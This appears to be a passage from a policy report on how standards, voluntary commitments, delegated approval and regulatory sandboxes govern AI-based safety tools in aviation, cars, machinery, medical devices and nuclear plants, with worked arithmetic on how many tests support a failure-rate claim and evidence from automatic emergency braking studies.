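Manufacturers sell aircraft worldwide and want one set of rules. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write them. The committee published a review of the existing standards, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), then began drafting a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft adds a separate stage for building and checking the model. After that stage, DO-178C and the equivalent hardware standard apply unchanged.

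In mid-2025, EUROCAE still aimed to publish the standard in December 2025. By August, the target in slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) was June 2026. In late 2026, the standard was still a draft with a target of 31 December, and the supporting documents, including the one on worked examples, were due in June 2027.

Even the finished text will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for anything more critical. EASA worries mainly about timing, since it needs the standard to support its own rules. FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model when it should focus on how well the finished model performs. The objection is reasonable, because a developer can follow every step and still produce a poor model. But test results alone cannot establish that a model performs well enough for the most critical functions, as the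 arithmetic below shows.

EASA's rules are unfinished too. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its last planned guidance paper, which adds Level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error, and took comments until August. So a company that wants approval today negotiates it case by case, using detailed but non-binding guidance.

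### Factories and cars

The general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, IEC 61508, has four safety levels and advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest. In 2024 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that is more favorable to AI. It puts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards and the second with extra methods, but nobody yet knows of adequate methods for the third. The report contains no requirements for products to comply with.

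One of its more practical ideas is to pair the AI with a simpler device. For example, a camera with a trained model could slow a robot when a person approaches, while an ordinary laser scanner cuts the power if anyone comes within a metre. The company can then base most of its safety claim on the scanner, which engineers know how to assess.

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. One older car standard deals with broken components, and another with systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation, such as a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to trained models. It calls for the manufacturer to provide a safety case, much as nuclear regulators do, and to monitor the cars once they are on the road. Like EASA, it covers data in detail. It sets no maximum failure rate, so two manufacturers could both follow it and sell cars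 that fail to detect pedestrians at quite different rates.

### Thirty thousand tests

Suppose a supplier wants to claim that its camera misses a person on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion when the device has to act. IEC 61508 would put this in its highest safety integrity level for a system that acts only occasionally. How many tests would the supplier need to support the claim if the camera never fails one?

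If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The supplier needs enough tests that a camera with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass them all only 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

Showing with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1 in 10,000 detections takes about 30,000 tests without a miss, which is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate. At one test a minute for eight hours a day, they would take about 62 working days. A single miss would raise the total to about 47,400 tests. At the same confidence level, 59 tests without a miss would be enough to claim the 95% detection rate in CPA's draft guide for digger cameras.

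The tests must also be independent. If a camera takes 25 pictures a second of the same man in the same place, those pictures count as roughly one demand. Tests of one person on one afternoon share the same light, clothing and mud on the lens, so 30,000 of them could provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent tests.

Pairing two devices greatly reduces the number of people missed if the devices fail independently. If the camera and the laser scanner each miss 1 person in 100, both will miss 1 in 10,000, and the supplier can support the 1-in-100 figure for each device with about 300 tests. But thick fog or a badly placed pile of earth might blind both at once, and the 1-in-10,000 figure would then greatly understate the risk.

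Aviation regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 40 years of flying by all the world's jets. DO-178C therefore relies on how engineers write and check the code. Regulators hesitate to allow trained models at Levels A and B because neither testing nor evidence from the development process is yet good enough there. For a failure that regulators will tolerate once in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough. A developer could run those hours in a realistic simulator, much as the designers of ACAS X tested their table in simulation.

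### When the site or the model changes

The calculation applies only to the test conditions. Suppose the camera does miss 1 person in 10,000 on a dry site, and the contractor then moves it to a valley where a tenth of the encounters happen in fog. If it misses 1 in 100 people in fog, its overall failure rate becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. That is about 11 times the rate on the supplier's certificate, even though the software hasn't changed.

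Retraining causes a different problem because it can shift every weight in a model, whereas an engineer who changes a line of ordinary code can often show which functions it affects. A retrained version that recognises kneeling workers better may recognise running ones worse, so strictly the supplier needs another 30,000 tests. It can reuse the old pictures, but if its engineers have studied the failures and tuned the model to fix them, passing again proves much less. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If the supplier tries 20 versions on fresh tests, and each is just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

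The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has the most developed process for approving changes to AI-based tools. Makers normally need its permission before they make a significant change to a device. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI two years later. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes, how the maker will carry out and test each one, and their risks.

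For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan would state where the new scans will come from, what score the new version must reach on scans kept out of training, and what the company will do if it falls short. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking FDA again. If the plan covers only adults, the company must ask FDA again before extending the software's use to children.

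This seems a sensible model for digger cameras, whose suppliers also send out updates. But it depends on the company running its own tests honestly and on the regulator having read the plan closely. A plan also cannot deal with a change that nobody foresaw, such as a hospital altering how it takes scans.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

FAA recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way of showing that software is safe. A manufacturer may propose another way but must then persuade FAA, so few do. An American agency can also write a standard into its regulations by reference, as the offshore regulator did with API's, which makes it illegal to breach the standard. In Britain, CPA's guide to digger cameras could gain legal weight as recognised good practice, which HSE and the courts consider when deciding what was reasonably practicable.

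The European Union has a more formal system, in which a law states general requirements and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to fill in the details. If the Commission is satisfied with the resulting text, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must treat its product as lawful unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that codes of practice, such as the EU's code for general-purpose AI, do not provide this presumption.

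The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies heavily on standards. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, which includes safety components in many regulated products, as well as systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure. The Act requires, for example, that the remaining risk be acceptable, but does not specify what level is acceptable. In May 2023, before the Act passed, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

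### The late standards

The duties for high-risk AI were due to start applying in August 2026. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said it had found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. It had also considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, and judged it unsuitable because its idea of risk differs from the Act's.

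In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version. Critics who spot a fault during the consultation may therefore have to wait years for a correction.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI. This is useful, but the standard does not specify how often a supplier's camera may miss a person, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything"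 is overstated.

By then the European Union had postponed the duties. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, delayed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. It cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. The extension resembles the airbag postponements more than the catalytic converter one, because it sets no interim requirements for companies. Companies that help write the standards gain time when the standards are late, but nobody has shown that any of them stalled on purpose, and the Commission's list of faults suggests that the standards were late because the work was difficult.

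The same law changes how the European Union will regulate a digger camera. It moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and into the law on machinery, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements that apply by August 2028. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to one that its maker intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A supplier might therefore be tempted to sell a camera that detects people as a productivity tool. The failure criterion should still cover some of these cameras, but a breakdown arguably doesn't increase the danger to a driver who never relied on the camera.

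### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on their AI committee. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% for universities and think tanks, and 9% for civil society groups. The Commission replies that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

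Neither count is very good. Company employees may be more likely to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, while people who call themselves independent may have clients in the industry. Counting people also ignores how much time each of them can spend. Experts join through national standards bodies, many of which charge fees, and a multinational can join in every country where it has an office. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A charity may be able to spare one person for a few hours a month, and a small firm usually can't spare anyone, even though it will have to follow the resulting standard.

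The EU pays some groups to take part in standard-setting. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the body that represents consumers and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, for work on all subjects, not only AI. A small-business group chairs the working group for standards on risk management and quality management. This makes simple capture by large technology companies less likely, though the Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still hold these groups back.

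In aviation, employees of Airbus and Thales chair the joint committee on machine learning. Both companies would have to follow the standard, but they also employ many of the people who understand the subject. A 2024 ruling by the EU Court of Justice made finished standards easier to obtain. The court held that harmonised standards, which standards bodies had been selling, are part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission says the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, which would show who argued for what.

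### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

Under the AI Act, makers of most high-risk systems check for themselves that their products meet the standard. In American aviation, the FAA authorises certain employees of a manufacturer to approve parts of a design on its behalf, an arrangement halfway between self-assessment and government inspection. The manufacturer pays these employees, but in this role they are supposed to act for the FAA.

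Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software used only one sensor at a time. On two flights, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

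By late 2016 FAA had delegated most of the plans for certifying the aircraft to Boeing, including the one that covered MCAS. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds. During development, Boeing made MCAS several times more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. In an investigation published in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transport committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for FAA reported undue pressure.

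The MCAS code did what Boeing had specified. The mistake was in the requirement and in an assumption about how frightened pilots behave, so tracing every line of code to a requirement could not have exposed it. A panel of international regulators found in 2019 that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function, because Boeing had spread its description across several documents. Only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

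In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation but kept the practice. FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and managers who put improper pressure on these employees face fines. Manufacturers must tell FAA about systems that can move the controls without the pilot's command. FAA also may not delegate decisions on new critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the employees who act for FAA, but that their managers could still influence their pay.

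The case for keeping delegation is mostly practical. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Company engineers also know the design better than an inspector who sees it for a few weeks, and airliners became far safer during the decades when the FAA delegated much of this work. An advisory committee to the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound. These arguments support delegating routine work, but they are much weaker for anything new, because the company's engineers also have little experience with it and a mistaken assumption can pass every later check.

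The FAA took roughly this approach with the Collins neural network, agreeing on the new kind of evidence directly with the company even though the function was minor. It has also experimented with returning powers gradually. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume signing off some finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing it in the other weeks.

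## Statistical studies of voluntary commitments and mandates

Automatic emergency braking offers unusually good evidence on whether voluntary commitments work. Twenty carmakers promised to fit it and published their progress every year, and researchers have since linked millions of their cars to police crash records. The system uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect a vehicle ahead, warns the driver if a collision is imminent, and brakes if the driver does too little.

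### The carmakers' promise

In September 2015, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) challenged carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard. Six months later, companies with more than 99% of the American market agreed (IIHS 2016). Each promised to install it on at least 95% of its cars and light trucks with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that began in September 2022. They had three more years for heavier vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups.

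The companies set themselves a low performance threshold. The car had to warn the driver early enough to meet part of NHTSA's existing test. It also had to slow by at least 10 miles an hour in one of two track tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. A car could meet the braking requirement by slowing from 25 to 15 miles an hour before hitting the target. Slowing that much is still useful, because a car at 15 miles an hour has only 36% of the kinetic energy it had at 25.

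Fifteen of the twenty companies had met the target before the final year, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Of the other five, Porsche was then at 70%, Maserati at 71%, General Motors (GM) at 73%, Jaguar Land Rover at 75% and Kia at 94%. A year later all five were between 96% and 100%. GM's increase mattered most because it sells far more cars in America than the other four.

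Heavier vehicles took longer. In 2023, 95% of GM's vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds had automatic braking, but only 6% of those above 8,500 pounds did. The commitment allowed this because it set no separate target for heavier vehicles. Stellantis, the last company to meet the combined target, had raised the share of its heavier vehicles with automatic braking from 47% to 100% by August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026).

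### Whether the promise saved three years

In 2016 NHTSA thought 2025 was the earliest it could realistically bring a rule into force, so it credited the promise with saving three years. IIHS estimated that the promise would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years. By 2023 IIHS had raised its estimates to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries.

This kind of estimate multiplies three numbers: the extra cars that have the system because of the promise, the rear-end crashes each would otherwise have caused, and the share of those crashes the system prevents. IIHS put that share at 40% in 2016 and about half in 2023. This change alone would raise the estimate from 28,000 crashes to 35,000, so the other half of the increase must come from other parts of the calculation. The number of extra cars is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knows what carmakers would have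 done without the promise.

Later events suggest that three years was an underestimate. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. Carmakers would have to comply from September 2029, six years after they met the promise's main target. But the rule is far stricter than the promise, and NHTSA could have issued a weaker one sooner. The promise may also have delayed the rule. In January 2017, NHTSA rejected a petition from consumer advocates for a mandate, partly because it thought the promise and its safety ratings were already leading carmakers to install the system.

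Another approach is to compare automatic braking with features that carmakers did not promise to fit. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, published the shares below in *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). The data cover nine carmakers that together have about 80% of the market. Lane-keeping assistance steers a drifting car back into its lane, and adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

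| Model year | Automatic braking | Lane-keeping assistance | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 2016 | 8.7% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 2017 | 25.3% | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| 2018 | 39.0% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| 2019 | 56.3% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| 2020 | 71.4% | 62.3% | 52.5% |
| 2021 | 80.0% | 69.3% | 59.5% |
| 2022 | 85.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| 2023 (to July) | 94.0% | 86.3% | 68.2% |

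Automatic braking, lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control spread at almost the same rate until 2018, two years after the promise, and then automatic braking spread faster. By 2023 it was about one year ahead of lane-keeping assistance and three years ahead of adaptive cruise control. Over the whole period, these carmakers sold about 5 million more cars with automatic braking than with lane-keeping assistance, and about 10 million more than with adaptive cruise control.

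Neither comparison isolates the effect of the promise. Lane-keeping assistance can use the same forward camera as automatic braking, so the promise probably made it cheaper to add, and the comparison would then understate the promise's effect. Safety ratings rewarded automatic braking but gave carmakers less reason to fit adaptive cruise control, which is mainly a convenience, so automatic braking's lead over it reflects the ratings as well as the promise.

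Still, 42,000 prevented crashes is a believable figure. Americans have somewhat under 2 million rear-end crashes a year in roughly 280 million vehicles, so about 0.6% of vehicles hit another from behind each year. At that rate, five million extra cars with automatic braking would otherwise cause about 30,000 of these crashes a year. The braking would prevent about half of them, or 45,000 over three years. The main doubt is how much of this reduction the voluntary commitment caused.

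### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

MITRE, the non-profit that pools airlines' safety data, also runs PARTS. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), MITRE matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states.

Police reports don't show how far each car travels, so researchers can't simply count crashes per car. PARTS compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Automatic braking should prevent the first kind of crash but make little difference to the second. The number of times cars were hit from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much they were on the road in traffic.

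Cars with the system ran into another car 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The first ratio is 58% lower. But cars with the system were also newer and had different drivers. After adjusting for the car's age and type, the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and several other factors, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%).

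This narrow interval accounts only for random variation. The real uncertainty is larger, because careful drivers may have been more likely to buy the system when it was optional, and PARTS could not tell whether drivers had switched it off. Cars that brake suddenly may also be hit from behind more often, which would lead the study to overstate the system's benefit. If automatic braking raised that risk by 5%, the true reduction would be about 46%.

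Two other results suggest that the estimate is roughly right. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models, even though nearly every buyer of the later models got the system, whether or not they were careful drivers. NHTSA's *PARTS* also describes a study that used actual mileage and found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. The same page reports a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

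PARTS found that automatic braking for pedestrians had a much smaller effect, reducing collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles by 9%. Braking for other vehicles was less effective in the dark, on wet roads, in large pickups and in models that failed NHTSA's braking tests. The last result is encouraging for regulators because it suggests that track tests predict performance on the road.

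A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which cars with the system made up an unusually large share of the crashes. These included curved roads, wintry surfaces and older drivers. For pedestrian braking, they also included collisions with people aged 15 to 19. These are only associations, but they can help engineers decide what to investigate.

Carmakers have considerable influence over PARTS. Every member must agree before it acts, and NHTSA has only one vote, although the government pays for the whole programme. The carmakers did let PARTS publish the poor result for pedestrians, which is some evidence that they don't suppress bad news. But PARTS publishes only combined results, so buyers cannot find out whose brakes work best, and it puts little pressure on the worst companies.

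### A much stricter law

NHTSA's May 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The automatic braking system must operate at up to 90 miles an hour for vehicles and 45 for pedestrians. The rule includes two tests for needless braking and bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

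Carmakers mainly objected to the requirement that the car never touch the target. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that no car had passed every run of every test, according to NHTSA's reply (2024). The carmakers wanted five successful runs out of seven to be enough to pass. If each run is independent, a car that avoids the target 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row, but a 99.6% chance of passing at least five out of seven.

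NHTSA replied that one car had come very close to meeting the rule in its 2023 tests. The car hit a target only in three of the five runs behind a braking vehicle, at about 3 miles an hour or less. It cost less than the average new car, and its makers had not designed it to meet the rule. IIHS found that 10% of 2023 models and 56% of 2024 models avoided a stationary target in every test run at 43 miles an hour.

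The carmakers' better argument was that the rule would cause needless braking. A car that must stop from a higher speed has to start braking earlier, when it is less clear whether a collision is coming. NHTSA had too little data to estimate how often cars would brake needlessly, so it assumed the rate would stay the same. But it put the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so needless braking would have to cancel out about 94% of the benefits before the rule did more harm than good. A bigger danger is probably that drivers will come to hate the system, as they hated the seat belt interlock.

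NHTSA changed little, and the Alliance's president called the outcome "a disastrous decision". Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the Alliance sued in January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and that the court soon paused the case while the new officials reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models still could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for evidence on needless braking and on whether the rule is practicable, so it may still weaken the tests.

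Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that carmakers had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The 90% figure doesn't rebut NHTSA's case for the delay, because most of those cars would fail the new tests. The group's argument about time is stronger, because the original deadline was still almost three years away.

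Harris and colleagues note that NHTSA expected its rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year. If carmakers made no improvements in the meantime, a two-year delay would eventually result in about 720 additional deaths. Carmakers are improving their systems anyway, so the actual number should be lower.

A looser test might have been a better compromise than a later deadline. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 6 miles an hour. NHTSA calculated that this would lead to one more pedestrian death and about 2,200 more pedestrian injuries a year, most of them minor, a loss of 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian braking. Losing all of those benefits for two years would do as much harm as allowing low-speed contact for about 40 years. This comparison assumes that the looser test would have let carmakers meet the 2029 deadline, which it might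 not have done if their cars hit pedestrians at well over 6 miles an hour in the dark.

### Electronic stability control and the cars already on the road

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. It became standard on one make of car in 1998, and a federal rule required it on all new cars from the 2012 model year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. When NHTSA issued that rule in 2007, carmakers already planned to fit the system to about 71% of their 2011 models, and NHTSA counted only the benefits of fitting it to the rest. Using the companies' own plans as the comparison gives a better basis for an estimate than the one for automatic braking, but the carmakers may have made those plans partly because they expected a rule.

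Many carmakers were adding stability control and automatic braking anyway. The stability control rule and the voluntary commitment on automatic braking extended these features to models whose makers would have left them off or charged extra for them. Neither measure required carmakers to invent much, but the new braking rule requires most of them to improve their systems considerably.

Voluntary commitments and mandates both take a long time to change the cars in use, because older cars stay on the road. Only 22% of light vehicles in use had stability control in 2012, even though the law by then required it on every new one. Safety+Health's *Safety technologies take about three decades to implement* reports a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, which found that a feature takes about 30 years from its first sale to reach about 95% of registered cars. Frontal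 airbags, which the study dates from 1984, were still missing from 13% of registered cars in 2010.

Automatic braking is also spreading slowly through the cars on the road. If each model year makes up about 5% of those cars, the shares PARTS published imply that only about 23% of American cars had the system in 2023, when 94% of new ones did. A voluntary commitment or mandate can make a feature standard sooner, but owners still have to replace their old cars. Crash totals will therefore respond slowly even to a policy that works perfectly, and researchers who look for an effect within two or three years may wrongly conclude that the policy failed.

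### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel any member for falling short.

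King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must by law report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers had figures for both members and non-members. They covered more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

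King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members cut pollution faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. Members also tended to be dirtier to begin with, which should have made improvement easier, because companies usually make the cheapest reductions first. They concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without cutting pollution, because nobody punished them for it.

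The study has some weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The factories also reported their own emissions, often as estimates. And non-members may have copied the codes, which would hide a real benefit.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, looked at accidents rather than pollution and estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. They tried to account for companies choosing whether to join by using the characteristics of each company's other plants to predict membership. This works only if those characteristics affect a plant's accidents solely through membership, which is hard to verify. An effect that large is also a little surprising for a programme without penalties.

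If both studies are right, the most likely explanation is that the harm falls on different people. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while steady pollution mostly harms neighbours. A promise without penalties may help managers do what is already in the company's interest, but may give them little reason to spend money on other people's safety.

### Random inspections

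Comparing inspected workplaces with others is usually misleading, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem for some of its inspections by choosing workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used these inspections as a natural experiment in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

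Researchers matched 409 workplaces that the regulator had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury logs, since an inspection might prompt an employer to keep better logs. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or company survival, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

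Both groups had to obey the same laws, so the experiment measures what an inspection adds to existing rules. It is strong evidence that checking compliance matters. But inspectors give advice as well as threatening fines, and the study can't separate the two effects. The result may also not apply to safer industries or to regulators with weaker powers. The experiment didn't test whether those workplaces would have been more dangerous without the rules.

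### Why carmakers kept their promise

The braking promise had a measurable target, so anyone could check whether GM had reached 95%. Responsible Care mostly lacked such targets, and people can disagree about whether a company has met a code that asks it to manage its plants responsibly. With a precise target, however, companies may do only what it measures, as GM did when it left its heavy pickups until later.

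Outside monitoring was also easier. Carmakers filed their figures in a public docket, and IIHS, NHTSA and the magazine Consumer Reports followed their progress. The companies vouched for their own systems' performance, but outsiders could buy a car and test it against a foam target. Promises about a company's internal practices, including many made by AI companies, are much harder for outsiders to check.

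Published ratings may have increased adoption as much as the voluntary commitment did. The commitment did not cover pedestrian braking, yet the share of new cars with it rose from 1.4% in 2015 to 91.9% in 2023. Ratings can't explain the whole rise, because nearly half of new cars had pedestrian braking by 2019, when IIHS introduced its pedestrian test, and it often needs only better software for a camera the car already has. The jump in cars that could stop from 43 miles an hour is stronger evidence that ratings mattered. It came as IIHS was making its test harder, although NHTSA had also proposed its rule by then.

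Ayres and Braithwaite's theory puts the most emphasis on the threat of a law, but the evidence for that condition is weaker here. NHTSA had the power to require automatic braking, but it told carmakers in 2016 that a rule was at least nine years away. About 80% of new cars already had the system when Congress ordered a rule in November 2021. The threat may have mattered more to the five companies that finished last, since they made their biggest gains after Congress acted, but the deadline for the voluntary commitment was also approaching.

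Cost probably mattered at least as much. Automatic braking was already on sale and getting cheaper, and only 20 companies had to agree. When NHTSA required a much better version, the carmakers' trade association sued.

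## Pilots and regulatory sandboxes

Millions of cars already had automatic braking when researchers measured its effect. But few firms have used AI-based safety tools for long, so much of the evidence about them comes from pilots. Companies and regulators use "pilot" and "sandbox" for three different activities.

In a mock application, a company and a regulator talk through a hypothetical request for approval. No machine runs, so the exercise can show what evidence the regulator would want but not whether the tool works. In a supervised trial, people try the tool at a real workplace while a regulator or researcher follows the results. This can reveal faults, false alarms and bad habits, at least in the conditions of the trial. With a waiver, the regulator lets companies depart from a safety rule for a limited time, usually in return for data. Only a waiver can show what happens without the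 rule, but it may expose people to more danger than the law normally allows.

### A mock application in the nuclear industry

In November 2022 the British government gave the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency £170,950 to run what ONR describes as the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation. An industry forum paid Adelard, a consultancy with experience of safety cases, to help. A panel of experts from industry and universities suggested uses of AI, scored them and picked two.

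One was a system that helps find structural defects in a plant. Human inspectors, supported by models, have about a 90% chance of detecting such a defect. The AI could recommend extra places to inspect, or it could rule out some inspections as unnecessary, which would reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Letting it rule out inspections is more dangerous because a mistake can leave a crack undetected, whereas an unnecessary extra inspection only wastes an inspector's time.

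The other was a robotic glovebox. A glovebox is a sealed container with gloves built into its wall so that technicians can handle radioactive material inside. Robot arms would replace the technicians' hands. In one version, a person steers the arms and the AI resists dangerous movements. In another, the AI does the whole job while a person supervises remotely.

Adelard first outlined a mock safety case whose main claims were that the company had identified the right requirements, that the system met them at the start, and that it would go on meeting them. Regulators, plant operators and AI specialists challenged the outline in a "sprint" workshop and chose four difficult topics for each application. Adelard then worked out those parts of the case in more detail. In "deep dive" workshops, participants asked whether each problem would rule the system out under current regulation and what evidence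 might solve it. The regulators had planned to work through the case in sequence, but realised that they might then discover a serious problem only near the end.

ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that companies should introduce AI in stages. A company might start with a system that only gives advice, on equipment that does not affect safety, and give it more authority as experience with it grows.

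The participants did not think anyone could yet estimate a failure rate for an AI component. Where a failure could do serious harm, they recommended assuming that the AI will fail every time. Suppose 1 in 1,000 blows from a robot arm breaks the wall of the glovebox, and the AI prevents 99% of blows. The company would like to claim that only 1 dangerous movement in 100,000 breaks the box. Under the participants' assumption, it can claim only 1 in 1,000, and if that is too often, it must build a stronger box. The workshop similarly settled on a container that can withstand any blow the arm could deliver.

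This assumption is sensible while suppliers cannot produce the tens of thousands of independent tests that a strong claim needs. But it gives a company no credit for a more reliable model, so it would become a bad rule if regulators kept it after the methods improved. ONR and the Environment Agency present it as temporary.

The participants wanted companies to lock the model and control every change to it, including retraining. They thought a system that keeps learning in use might serve as an aid, but that a company probably could not justify relying on it for safety. A company that moves a model to a new phase of operation should assume that the old training data is inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Even a change in lighting or an ageing motor might alter how the glovebox robot behaves, so the participants also suggested separate monitors that could put it into a safe state.

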